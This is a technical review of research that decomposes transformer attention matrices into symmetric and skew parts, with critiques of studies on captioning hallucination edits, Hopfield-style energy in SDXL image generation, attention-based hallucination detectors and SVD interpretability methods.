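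Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they note that the full edit fits the query weights exactly, while a one-part edit is only the closest version the query weights allow. The full edit fits because each v_k already lies in the key space. They don't report how large the gap is for any head or model, though c² can be computed quickly from the weights alone.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the spaces that different heads read from and write to. It uses a related measure, the projection kernel, which adds up the squared cosines of the angles between two spaces. For the query and key spaces of a single Qwen head, the measure would range from 0 for no overlap to 128 for identical spaces. Two random spaces of that size would score about 4.6, and a head that scored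 this low would be close to the adjective-noun case.

Qwen's heads can't all be that extreme. If they were, removing six modes from N would weaken the top three links of W, and removing three from S would weaken fewer, yet the symmetric edit had a much larger effect on CHAIR_s. Some strong links may have similar query and key directions. For a single link where the cosine between them is 0.9, c² for the main eigenvector of S is 0.95, so the symmetric edit acts on it at almost full strength. The fault could then lie in similarity matching, as the paper proposes, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the two edits removing different amounts of the same links.

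### Positions outside the edited matrix

All three models use rotary position embeddings, so W gives the interaction between two token vectors only at distance zero. The paper calculates its edits without the rotation and lists position effects as a limitation. This omission affects the interpretation of the results but not the measured rates, because the complete model, including the rotation, generated the captions.

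The rotation leaves the full edit mostly intact, because the edit makes queries ignore the same directions of token space at every distance. However, those directions were the strongest at distance zero and may not be the strongest between a caption word and an image token many positions away. The problem is worse for a one-part edit. The rotation acts between the changed query weights and the old key weights, so a change that is symmetric at distance zero can be partly or wholly antisymmetric at other distances.

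The hand-built rotary head attended to the previous token with no skew part in W, and trained heads can do much the same. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, trained small two-layer rotary models with a penalty that made W almost perfectly symmetric. Previous-token heads still formed, and they preferred the previous token just as they did in models without the penalty. Removing N from a head like this would change nothing, although the head is entirely directional. So even if the skew edit clearly had no effect on invented objects, direction could still play a role in them.

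A cleaner experiment would leave the query weights unchanged and give each head extra query and key entries that the model doesn't rotate. An extra query entry of -λ (p · x_i) and an extra key entry of p · x_j would subtract exactly λ (p · x_i)(p · x_j) from the score, at any distance between the tokens. Two such pairs of entries would do the same for a pair of modes in N. The extra entries would make the model slightly slower, which doesn't matter for a diagnosis.

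Editing one head at a time would also be worthwhile. Li did this in GPT-2 small, which has no rotation, by replacing each head's W with S or N alone. Summed over the 144 heads, removing S raised the loss on ordinary text 6.7 times as much as removing N, and removing N from any single head raised it by at most 0.02. But removing N from one induction head, L5H1, raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77. Tiwari and colleagues edited all 252 query heads in nine of Qwen's layers at once, so they could easily have missed a few heads whose skew part matters for naming objects.

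## Energy and circulation in image-generating models

Tiwari and colleagues weakened parts of the query-key matrix to try to remove a fault. Cho, Han and Jin (2026) mostly enlarged the skew part instead, in models that generate images from captions (*Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition*). Their main model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), starts from random noise and removes it over 30 steps. In each step, attention heads pass information between tokens that represent patches of the image. The model sometimes blends features that don't belong together and draws, for example, a body with three legs. Cho and colleagues explain these blends with the theory of Hopfield networks, in which symmetric connections define an energy and skew connections add circulation.

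### How a Hopfield network settles

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged copy. In the notation now common, each of n units has a state s_i of +1 or -1, and J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Units have no connection to themselves. They update one at a time, each taking the sign of its field, h_i = sum over j of J_ij s_j. The energy is

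E = -1/2 × (sum over i and j of J_ij s_i s_j)

If J is symmetric and unit i changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by -Δs_i h_i. A unit only flips towards the sign of its field h_i, so Δs_i and h_i have the same sign and the energy falls. There are finitely many states, so the network must eventually stop changing.

The network stores patterns by setting J_ij to the sum of p_i p_j over all patterns p, divided by n. The stored patterns have low energy, but so do some blends of them. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the example of a majority vote among three random patterns. The network can get stuck in this blend, whose energy is about -3n/8, compared with -n/2 for a stored pattern.

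Such a blend is easier to disturb than a memory. With few patterns stored, every unit in a memory has a field of strength about 1. In the blend, the strength is 3/2 for the quarter of units where all three patterns agree, but only 1/2 for the rest. An opposing field of strength 0.7 could therefore flip most units in the blend but none in the memory.

Skew connections can keep a network from settling. Take two units with J_12 = 1 and J_21 = -1, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 and unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1. If they start at (1, 1) and update in turn, unit 2 first, they go through (1, -1), (-1, -1) and (-1, 1), then return to (1, 1) and repeat the cycle. In a network with both kinds of connection, the energy depends only on the symmetric part, but each unit responds to its whole field. A flip therefore raises the energy when the skew part of the unit's field is larger in magnitude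 than the symmetric part and has the opposite sign.

Cho and colleagues rely on a 1995 calculation showing that adding a random antisymmetric part exponentially reduces the total number of stable states. If that part is small and the network stores few patterns, recall is barely affected. This suggests that some antisymmetry could remove false states while leaving the memories in place.

Later simulations were less encouraging. Zhang, Dasgupta and Singh (2000), in *Retrieval Properties of a Hopfield Model with Random Asymmetric Interactions*, found that adding asymmetry let more random starting states reach a memory, but did not help the network recover memories from more heavily damaged copies. The false states that disappeared had attracted very few starting states. Singh (2003), in *Synchronous Dynamics of a Hopfield Model with Random Asymmetric Interactions*, updated all the units at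 once, as attention does, in a network of 500 units with 50 memories. Starting from a copy with 70% of its units correct, the symmetric network recovered the memory 78% of the time and ended in a false state 14% of the time. With an antisymmetric part about 0.63 times the size of the symmetric part, those figures were 35% and 38%.

### Why the skew part has no energy

Cho and colleagues apply this theory with the table of scores, T = X W X^T, in place of J. The state is a feature, ξ, with one number for each patch, like a column of X. Its energy is -1/2 ξ^T T ξ. If u = X^T ξ, the skew part of W contributes u^T N u to ξ^T T ξ. This term is zero because a vector's skew score with itself is always zero, so only the symmetric part, S, affects the energy.

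Cho and colleagues point out that enlarging the antisymmetric part of the matrix, T_N, leaves the energy landscape unchanged, but T_N can still change the state's energy. If the state ξ moves at the rate T_N ξ, its length stays constant while its energy changes at the rate -(T_S ξ) · (T_N ξ), where T_S is the symmetric part. This rate usually isn't zero. For example, if T_S is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and T_N has rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0), then T_N lowers the energy at the state (1, 1) and raises it at (1, -1). "Circulation" here means rotation around the origin, and the path can cross the contours of the energy.

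### Stability and image quality

Cho and colleagues measure the stability of the features that attention produces. For each feature ξ, they compute the symmetric field h = T_S ξ and report:

- the negative energy, -E, which is half the dot product of ξ and h
- the instability fraction, the share of patches where ξ and h have opposite signs
- the alignment, the cosine of the angle between ξ and h

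This is a different kind of stability from the eigenvalue guarantee for S-D attention.

They generated 1,000 images for each of 10 captions and compared these measures with four automatic metrics. The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people find an image, CLIPScore measures how well it matches the caption, and ImageReward predicts human preferences for an image given its caption. LPIPS diversity measures how much images generated from the same caption differ in appearance. The table gives rank correlations with alignment, with columns in the order of SDXL's layers.

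| Metric | Down blocks | Middle blocks | Up blocks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LPIPS diversity | -0.19 | -0.25 | -0.24 | -0.30 |
| CLIPScore | -0.20 | -0.04 | 0.14 | -0.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.15 | -0.09 | -0.19 | -0.07 |

The strongest correlation for any of the three measures is -0.34, between -E and diversity in the middle blocks. Images with more stable features tend to be more attractive and less varied, but the relationship is weak. For CLIPScore and ImageReward, the sign of the correlation depends on the block. If the correlations pool all ten captions, they may partly reflect differences between captions, since some subjects are easier to draw well.

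A second comparison, on 1,000 different captions, has the same problem. Images in the top fifth for alignment had an average ImageReward of 0.69, compared with -0.05 for the bottom fifth. But the two groups have different captions, which may explain the gap. Among repeated images of the same ten captions, the overall correlation was slightly negative.

The measures can also change when attention doesn't. Adding a constant c to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it adds c/2 times the square of the sum of ξ's entries to -E, so a feature can become "more stable".

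### Scaling the skew part

The intervention needs no training. In each self-attention layer, Cho and colleagues compute the usual output, then compute it again with N multiplied by α. They add β times the difference between the two outputs to the usual output and rescale the result.

For small changes, this is roughly the same as multiplying N directly by 1 + β(α - 1), so α and β act almost as a single setting. For example, α = 1.05 and β = 5 make N about 25% larger. The table sorts the results for 1,000 captions by this combined strength.

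| α, β | β(α - 1) | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | CLIPScore | -E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 5.644 | 0.546 | 0.2638 | 3,248 |
| 1.05, 5 | 0.25 | 5.666 | 0.576 | 0.2632 | 3,174 |
| 1.05, 6 | 0.30 | 5.675 | 0.557 | 0.2626 | 3,153 |
| 1.05, 7.5 | 0.375 | 5.683 | 0.517 | 0.2612 | 3,119 |
| 1.10, 4 | 0.40 | 5.697 | 0.499 | 0.2605 | 3,105 |
| 1.15, 3 | 0.45 | 5.704 | 0.445 | 0.2597 | 3,087 |
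| 1.10, 5 | 0.50 | 5.717 | 0.442 | 0.2593 | 3,060 |
| 1.10, 6 | 0.60 | 5.735 | 0.353 | 0.2573 | 2,992 |
| 1.15, 4 | 0.60 | 5.734 | 0.338 | 0.2576 | 2,989 |

As N grows, the images become slightly more attractive and match their captions slightly less well. ImageReward rises a little at first but has fallen below its starting value by the time the strength reaches 0.375. At α = 1.20 and β = 5, which roughly doubles N, the images degrade severely. On 350 captions, ImageReward dropped from 0.49 to -1.49 and the Aesthetic Score from 5.64 to 5.23. Individual images can go wrong at much lower strengths. Cho and colleagues show images made at a strength of 0.15 in which a train has left its tracks and a groom no longer carries his bride.

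Stability falls as the Aesthetic Score rises in the edited images, although the two rose together across unedited images. Greater stability in this sense therefore doesn't explain why the edited images are more attractive. The paper's title mentions a balance between fidelity and diversity, but Cho and colleagues report LPIPS diversity only for unedited images, so they haven't shown that the edit makes images more varied.

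An "adaptive" version sets the strength using η, the symmetry score of each layer's score table. At the setting that ruined the images, this version scored 0.57 on ImageReward, above the unedited 0.49. But its formula multiplies α - 1 by η and β by 1 - η, so the strength is multiplied by η(1 - η), which is at most a quarter. This reduces the nominal strength of 1 to 0.25 or less, and fixed settings that weak also did no harm. A fair comparison would give the adaptive and fixed versions the same average strength.

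### Repairing images or redrawing them

Cho and colleagues argue that circulation helps when the model is stuck in a false mixture and otherwise does harm. Their main evidence is that the edit improved the worst fifth of images and worsened the best fifth. With α = 1.05 and β = 6, ImageReward rose by 0.53 for the images that had scored lowest on it.

Any edit that redraws an image would tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest, because those scores are partly luck and a second attempt at the same caption is unlikely to repeat it. The experiment needed a control that generated new images from the same captions with different noise.

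Two other results suggest that redrawing explains much of the gain. With α = 1.15 and β = 4, ImageReward fell by 0.21 on average across all captions, yet the worst fifth still gained 0.38. Cho and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, and report only settings with α below 1, which shrink N. With α = 0.90 and β = 3, N became about 30% smaller and ImageReward for the worst fifth rose by 0.51, almost exactly what SDXL gained when N became 30% larger. The models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but if extra circulation frees the model from false mixtures, reducing it shouldn't work just as well.

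### Whether the skew part is special

Cho and colleagues didn't compare their edit with a random change or a change to S of the same size. The only alternative they tried was changing the attention temperature, which multiplies all the scores by the same number, and for that comparison they give example images but no measurements.

Temperature needs a proper comparison because the edit partly consists of it. Multiplying N by γ changes the score from i to j into

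(1 + γ)/2 × (score from i to j) - (γ - 1)/2 × (score from j to i)

At γ = 1.25, the modified score is 1.125 times the original score minus 0.125 times the reverse score. Scaling up the original score sharpens attention, as a lower temperature would. Subtracting the reverse score penalises mutual attention, and only this change involves direction. One could separate their effects by multiplying all the scores by 1.125 in one run and subtracting 0.125 times the reverse scores in another.

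Hopfield theory gives a reason to expect little difference between the effects of skew changes and random ones. Singh calculated that in the first update, a random antisymmetric part acts exactly like noise, affecting the network's recall of the pattern as much as a random symmetric part of the same size would. Symmetry starts to matter only in the second update, but an attention layer makes just one update before passing its result to a layer with different weights. The skew part of a trained model isn't random, so it could still have a distinct effect, but showing this would require a test against random changes.

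### Whether attention lowers this energy

A head can raise the quadratic energy even if its skew part is zero. For example, if two patches have vectors (1, 1) and (-1, 1), and W is half the identity matrix, the score table is the identity. The first feature across the two patches is ξ = (1, -1), with energy -1. The softmax gives each patch 73% of its own value and 27% of the other's, so the feature becomes (0.46, -0.46) and its energy rises to -0.21. The symmetric field has an alignment of 1 with this feature, but the energy still rises because averaging shrinks the difference between the patches.

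The softmax does minimise something, but not this energy. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, prove that for fixed scores, the attention pattern A is the unique minimum of

-(sum of A_ij T_ij) + τ × (sum of A_ij log A_ij)

where τ is the temperature. Their result doesn't require symmetric scores. The skew part enters this "free energy" like any other score, so it isn't an outside force that disturbs an energy set by S.

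Dehghani explains that attention also exactly matches one step of a newer kind of Hopfield network if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. Ordinary heads, however, use different weights for keys and values. The network's energy also contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the quadratic form.

*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) comes closest to defining an energy for the vectors that a self-attention layer updates. It proves that such a layer, applied continuously to vectors of fixed length, lowers an energy if its value matrix equals S and all skew scores between the vectors in the text or image are zero. A model that meets both conditions has no circulation to scale.

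The landscape also changes from layer to layer, because a head uses its score table only once. But SDXL reuses the same layers in each of its 30 steps, which is the best argument for treating it as a network that settles. Following a feature in one layer through all 30 steps would test this by showing whether its energy falls and whether a larger N makes it leave false mixtures sooner.

### Direction without word order

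Image patches have no sequential order, and SDXL's self-attention has no causal mask, so the scores in both directions between two patches affect the image. SDXL therefore avoids GPT-2's problem of discarded scores, but it is still unclear what the antisymmetric part would represent.

The antisymmetric part, N, could represent direction in space. If patch vectors carry position, a head might attend from each patch to the one on its left. S would then give the left and right neighbours equally high scores, and N would distinguish between them, as in the previous-token head. Averaging the skew scores over all pairs of patches with the same offset would reveal such a directional preference.

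The skew part, N, could also represent different roles among patches. Background patches might attend to an object to pick up its lighting, while the object's patches don't attend to the background. The split would divide this one-way link equally between S and N. Or every patch might attend to the same few patches, which adds a ranking of the form w_j - w_i to N. The ranking creates no circulation, because its scores add up to zero around any loop. Centring the skew table by rows and columns removes the ranking and leaves only cyclic preferences, like those in rock-paper-scissors.

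The split can't be applied to the relation between caption and image, where direction would be easiest to interpret. SDXL relates image patches to the caption through separate cross-attention heads. Text vectors and patch vectors have different dimensions, so the query-key matrix in these heads isn't square and has no symmetric or antisymmetric part.

Cho and colleagues show that SDXL produces recognisable objects when it uses only S, and irregular fine detail when it uses only N. This doesn't necessarily mean that S encodes objects and N encodes detail, because removing N changes the scores much less than removing S does. The symmetry scores they report for SDXL's score tables are about 0.66, so S accounts for 83% of the squared size. They don't examine which patches N connects.

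## Splitting the attention pattern after the softmax

The studies described so far split a head's weights or its scores, both of which can change without changing what the head does. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the attention pattern itself.

Dahlem and colleagues study hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. A growing number of tools try to detect them with measures computed from the eigenvalues or singular values of attention patterns. Dahlem and colleagues prove that a large class of such measures give the same value for a pattern and its transpose, and test whether the size of the skew part adds useful information.

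### The normalised pattern and G

Let A_ij be the share of attention that token i gives token j. Each row of A sums to one, but the columns needn't. The sum of column j, written d_j, is the total attention that token j receives. Dahlem and colleagues divide each column by the square root of its sum:

M_ij = A_ij / √d_j

Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, use an equivalent normalisation and show why it helps. The largest singular value of M is always 1. For A, it is √n if all n tokens attend only to the first one, so it mostly reflects how much attention one token receives.

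M has a symmetric part M_S and a skew part M_N, defined as for any square matrix. The asymmetry coefficient is

G = ‖M_N‖/‖M‖

G is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1/√2, or about 0.71, for an even split between symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The symmetry score of M is 1 - 2G², so G is the same kind of measure as s and ρ, applied to a different matrix.

### Why these measures can't show direction

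The singular values of M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of M M^T. Transposing M replaces this product with M^T M. If M M^T v = λ v and λ isn't zero, then M^T v is an eigenvector of M^T M with the same λ, so the two products have the same eigenvalues. M and M^T therefore have the same singular values.

An attention pattern M and its transpose have the same singular values. They also have the same symmetric part, since swapping M and M^T leaves (M + M^T)/2 unchanged. Anything computed from the singular values alone, or from the symmetric part alone, is therefore the same for both.

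Here is an example without a causal mask:

| Attention from | Pattern: to token 1 / 2 / 3 | Transpose: to token 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 |
| Token 2 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.8 / 0.2 |

Each column sums to one, so M = A. Information moves from the key token to the query token, so in the first pattern it moves from token 3 to 2, from 2 to 1 and from 1 back to 3. In the second it moves in the opposite direction. Both patterns have singular values of 1, 0.72 and 0.72, and the same symmetric part, with 0.2 on the diagonal and 0.4 everywhere else.

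G is 0.69 for both, because transposing only reverses the sign of M_N. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that G measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction.

G can distinguish some attention patterns that have the same singular values. Reordering the columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. For three tokens, the singular values are 1, 1 and 1 both when each token attends only to itself and when each attends only to the next, with the last attending to the first. G is 0 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

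The theorem matters less for a decoder, because transposing a masked pattern would make tokens attend to later tokens, which the mask forbids. A detector for decoders therefore never has to distinguish a pattern from its transpose.

### Which detectors the theorem covers

Dahlem and colleagues name three detectors, LLM-Check, EigenTrack and LapEigvals, but the theorem clearly covers only part of one of them.

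*LLM-Check*, by Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, computes one score from attention and another from the model's hidden activations. The attention score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its diagonal, so the theorem's conclusion applies. The other score and EigenTrack's features come from covariance matrices of activations. They don't use the attention pattern, and Dahlem and colleagues' table places them outside the theorem's scope.

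LapEigvals, introduced by Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, doesn't symmetrise anything, although Dahlem and colleagues' table lists it as using a symmetrised graph. For each token, the method takes the average attention the token receives from itself and later tokens, then subtracts the token's attention to itself. Because a masked pattern is triangular, these differences are the eigenvalues of the method's matrix. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) points out that these eigenvalues mainly reflect which tokens attract the most attention.

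Transposing the pattern changes these values. For the masked pattern with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), they are -0.43, -0.10 and 0, and for its transpose they are 0, 0 and -0.17.

The theorem does cover some later detectors. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) averages a layer's attention patterns over its heads and symmetrises the result before computing eigenvalues. *CHORD* (2026) adapts LapEigvals by symmetrising each pattern. Viganò and colleagues' uncertainty measure uses the squared singular values of M.

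Dahlem and colleagues also include Lookback Lens, which compares how much generated tokens attend to the prompt with how much they attend to other generated text. This seems to be a mistake, because in a transposed masked pattern generated tokens don't attend to the prompt at all, which changes the ratio between the two.

### What G measures under a causal mask

A causal mask makes every link between two different tokens one-way, and one-way links divide equally between the symmetric and skew parts. Attention from a token to itself is entirely symmetric. If q is the share of ‖M‖² on the diagonal, then

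G² = (1 - q)/2

So G can't exceed 1/√2 in a decoder, and it can't equal 1/√2 because the first token can attend only to itself.

Dahlem and colleagues prove this ceiling for masked patterns whose entries depend only on the distance between tokens. It actually holds for every attention pattern, with or without a mask. By the formula from the first section,

‖M_N‖² = (‖M‖² - Tr(M²))/2

and Tr(M²) is a sum of products of shares, none of which is negative. No attention pattern can therefore have a skew part larger than its symmetric part, although a table of scores can.

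The formula for masked patterns also shows that G depends only on q in a decoder. G measures how much tokens attend to others instead of themselves, after normalisation, and contains no other information about order or direction. A high G doesn't require any learning. A head that ignores its input and spreads attention evenly over the visible tokens has a G of about 0.64 for a 100-token text. Dahlem and colleagues report values of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 for Pythia. The same head has a G of 0.33 for a three-token text, so G also varies with text length.

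They attribute high values partly to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a lot of attention from the rest of the sequence. They prove that if every later token gives the first at least a share c of its attention, then G is at least c/2 at any length. This bound holds for A but not for the normalised matrix M, which they use to define G. Suppose the first of 101 tokens gives all its attention to itself, and each of the others gives half to the first and half to itself. Then G is 0.50 when computed from A but 0.07 when computed from M, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.25.

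### Conductance, the symmetric measure

The main symmetric measure in the tests is conductance. It treats the pattern as a network with a query and a key for each token, where the attention shares are the strengths of the connections. If this network is divided into two groups, the conductance of the division is the total strength of the connections between the groups, divided by the total strength attached to whichever group has less. The conductance of the whole pattern is the lowest value over all possible divisions, so it is zero if the two halves of a text never attend to each other.

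Checking every division is impractical, so Dahlem and colleagues estimate conductance from the second singular vectors of M. They also use the second singular value, σ_2, which is close to 1 when conductance is low.

They interpret low conductance as attention concentrated on a few tokens, and high conductance as attention spread too thinly, but conductance measures how separate groups of tokens are from each other. If every token attends only to the first, all the attention is on one token, yet the conductance is 1, the highest possible.

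Their case for G has a similar problem. A head whose tokens attend only to themselves divides into completely separate pieces, so its conductance is zero, as one of their figures shows. Yet they present G as the only one of their measures that detects such heads.

### Testing the measures on hallucinated answers

Dahlem and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5 (an encoder-decoder model), then repeated the main measurements on newer decoders, including Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with correct and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, TruthfulQA and the medical dataset MedHallu. Each model read a supplied answer once instead of writing its own, and the researchers summarised its attention patterns over all heads and layers. The results therefore concern how models process false text, which may differ from how they produce it.

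The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. They used the labels to choose whether high or low values indicate hallucination, so even a useless measure would tend to score slightly above 0.5.

Length is a serious confounder because HaluEval's hallucinated answers are usually longer. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.74 on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues therefore compared answers within groups of similar length and removed any remaining linear effect of length in each group. This lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. The corrected HaluEval figures depend mostly on medium-length answers, since very short answers are almost never hallucinated and very long ones almost always are.

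After this correction, they give a range of 0.62 to 0.84 for the symmetric measures, but that range covers only the better results. Even if we take the best of three symmetric measures for each combination of model and dataset, 8 of the 15 combinations fall below 0.62, including every one on TruthfulQA.

The table shows corrected AUROC for simple classifiers trained on the three symmetric measures, on the variation in G between heads, or on all four.

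| Model and dataset | Symmetric measures | G | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, HaluEval | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, MedHallu | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-160M, HaluEval | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M, MedHallu | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| BERT, HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| BERT, MedHallu | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5 decoder, HaluEval | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5 decoder, MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
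| Llama 3.1 8B, HaluEval | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Hallucinated answers tend to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu. Anyone using conductance as a detector would therefore need labelled examples of the same kind of question to know which values indicate hallucination.

### The two exceptions for G

G performs close to chance except with Pythia-160M and Flan-T5 on HaluEval. The paper's introduction attributes the Flan-T5 result to cross-attention, where the decoder attends to the encoder's tokens, but the 0.78 comes from the decoder's self-attention. G isn't defined for cross-attention when the numbers of queries and keys differ, because the attention pattern isn't square.

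Dahlem and colleagues hypothesize that Flan-T5's self-attention becomes more symmetric when cross-attention finds the right context, and that Pythia has to overcome the recency bias created by its rotary positions. Both models have causal masks here, so a simpler description is that correct and hallucinated answers differ in how much tokens attend to themselves. LLM-Check's attention score is computed directly from tokens' attention to themselves, and reaches 0.77 on the same Flan-T5 test, almost the same as G. On Pythia-160M it reaches only 0.70, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

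The Pythia result also looks peculiar to one model, because G was not similarly high in other sizes of Pythia or in the newer decoders, which use rotary positions too.

Adding G to the symmetric measures raised AUROC by 0.012 on average across the 15 combinations. The improvement was statistically clear in five of them, three with Pythia-160M, one with BERT, and one with Flan-T5's cross-attention. G shouldn't be usable in that last case, which is a reason to be cautious about the other small gains.

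For Llama on HaluEval, adding G raised AUROC from 0.721 to 0.745. Dahlem and colleagues credit this gain to information about orientation, but G can't contain any, because G is the same for a pattern and its transpose.

### Does the skew part carry the interesting information?

These tests give little support to the idea that the skew part carries the interesting information, but they don't refute it. In decoders, G measures how much tokens attend to themselves. It can't be used to infer N, the skew part of the weights, because under the causal mask even a head with a symmetric W has a skew part in its pattern whenever a token attends to an earlier one.

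BERT was the only model tested in which the skew part of a self-attention pattern could reflect a learned preference for one direction, because its tokens can attend both ways. In BERT, G alone scored slightly higher than the three symmetric measures together on all three datasets, most clearly on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC was 0.59 against 0.54. This hints that asymmetry matters in BERT, though an AUROC of 0.59 is too low for a detector to be useful in practice.

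Testing whether direction matters requires a measure that changes sign when the pattern is transposed. In BERT, one could subtract attention to later tokens from attention to earlier ones. Dahlem and colleagues tried a more general version that compares M - M^T with a chosen template. In exploratory tests, it recovered the direction that G loses and added some signal in certain models, but it didn't work as a detector across all models.

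## Other ways to take the same matrix apart

A symmetry score doesn't show which tokens a head connects or which of their features it responds to. Other methods for explaining why a head attends where it does start from the same attention score, x_i^T W x_j, but some also need texts, or a second trained network that supplies features.

### Singular value decomposition

Tiwari and colleagues used the singular value decomposition (SVD) to edit captioning models. Each SVD mode, σ_k u_k v_k^T, is a one-way link from a query direction u_k to a key direction v_k. The adjective-noun head, W = u v^T, is a single mode in the SVD, but splitting it into symmetric and antisymmetric parts gives two matrices of rank 2.

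If every query direction in a head is at right angles to every key direction, the SVD already gives all the sizes in the split. Each mode of size σ appears in S as eigenvalues of σ/2 and -σ/2, and in N as two singular values of σ/2. Trained heads may be close to this case. O'Desky sorted the eigenvalue sizes of S and the singular values of N in each head, and the median correlation between the two lists was at least 0.986 in every model. But this is weak evidence, because sorted lists tend to correlate strongly anyway.

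In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) used the SVD to test whether image models attend to similar or different things. They studied 16 models from six families. They first measured attention directly, on 2,001 images that each show one odd object among several similar ones. In most models, tokens in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object. In later layers, more attention went to the background and other objects.

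Pan and colleagues then looked for this trend in the weights. For each mode they took the cosine of the angle between u_k and v_k, which is 1 if the mode links identical directions, 0 if it links perpendicular ones and -1 if it links opposite ones. The average, weighted by singular value, was high in early layers and fell in later ones. In several models, including the DINO and DeiT families, it rose again in the last few layers. They suspect the training task is the cause. SimMIM, a model trained to fill in hidden patches, attended more to similar features in its last layers, but this stopped after further training to classify images.

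Their average is closely related to the split. The sum of σ_k (u_k · v_k) is the trace of W, so

average cosine = Tr(W) / (sum of σ_k)

N has zeros on its diagonal, so the trace depends only on S. Unlike the symmetry score, the average changes sign when the matrix is negated. For a single link between unit vectors with cosine t, the average is t and the symmetry score is t². The identity matrix and its negative both have s = 1, but their averages are 1 and -1, so the average can distinguish matching from avoidance.

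An average near zero is as ambiguous as a symmetry score near zero. A random head of GPT-2's size has an average within about 0.005 of zero, and so does the hand-built induction head, even though it matches identical words.

The modes can also be misleading, because the SVD forces them to be perpendicular. Suppose a head links adjectives to nouns and pronouns to names with equal strength, and the query directions for adjectives and pronouns have a cosine of 0.5. Instead of these two links, the SVD returns a mode of size 1.22 that links "adjective plus pronoun" to "noun plus name", and a mode of size 0.71 that links "adjective minus pronoun" to "noun minus name". Pan and colleagues report that many modes in their models are interpretable, for example as links between parts of an object, but a mode needn't correspond to one thing the head has learned.

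### Large modes that do nothing

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention* that weighting modes by singular value can overstate the importance of a large mode. If all tokens have nearly the same component along u_k, and likewise along v_k, the mode adds nearly the same number to every score, and the softmax cancels it. They therefore multiply each singular value by the geometric mean of the tokens' variances along u_k and v_k.

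They tested this by deleting the lowest-ranked modes from trained models. A RoBERTa-base question-answering model had an F1 score of 70.81 before any deletion. When they deleted modes from layers 4 to 7, ranking by singular value alone reduced the score to 20.73. Ranking with the variances as well reduced it only to 59.77, even though this kept about ten fewer modes per head. In a vision transformer, the two rankings' results differed by less than one percentage point, so Pan and colleagues' averages may be less affected than the RoBERTa result suggests.

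However, using variances introduces a new mistake. In the hand-built head where every token attends to the full stop, W = u b^T and all tokens have the same component along u. The variance along u is zero, so this ranking gives the mode no importance, even though deleting it would make attention uniform. Replacing the query-side variance with the average squared component would avoid this.

The deletion test shows that some modes are dispensable, but not what any mode means. The ranking also isn't comparable between layers. Discarding 30% of the total importance from layers 8 to 11 of RoBERTa-base lowered performance by only 1.75 points, while discarding the same share from layers 4 to 7 lowered it by 11.

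The SVD of W also changes under the edits that make the symmetry score unreliable, such as stretching the token vectors or adding query-only terms. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds the biases into the matrix before decomposing it, which lets the key bias affect the modes even though it never affects attention in a model without rotary positions. A better option is to decompose row-centred scores, as *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) does. The split divides a pure key preference in half even after centring, but this decomposition keeps it in one piece because a table whose rows are all the same has rank 1.

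### Separating position from content

Song and Zhong address text order more directly, by taking apart the token vectors instead of W. If p is the average effect of a token's position and c is everything else in its vector apart from the global mean, the pairwise part of the score becomes

p_i^T W p_j + p_i^T W c_j + c_i^T W p_j + c_i^T W c_j

A head that attends purely by position should get its pattern from the first term, and a head that matches words should get it from the last.

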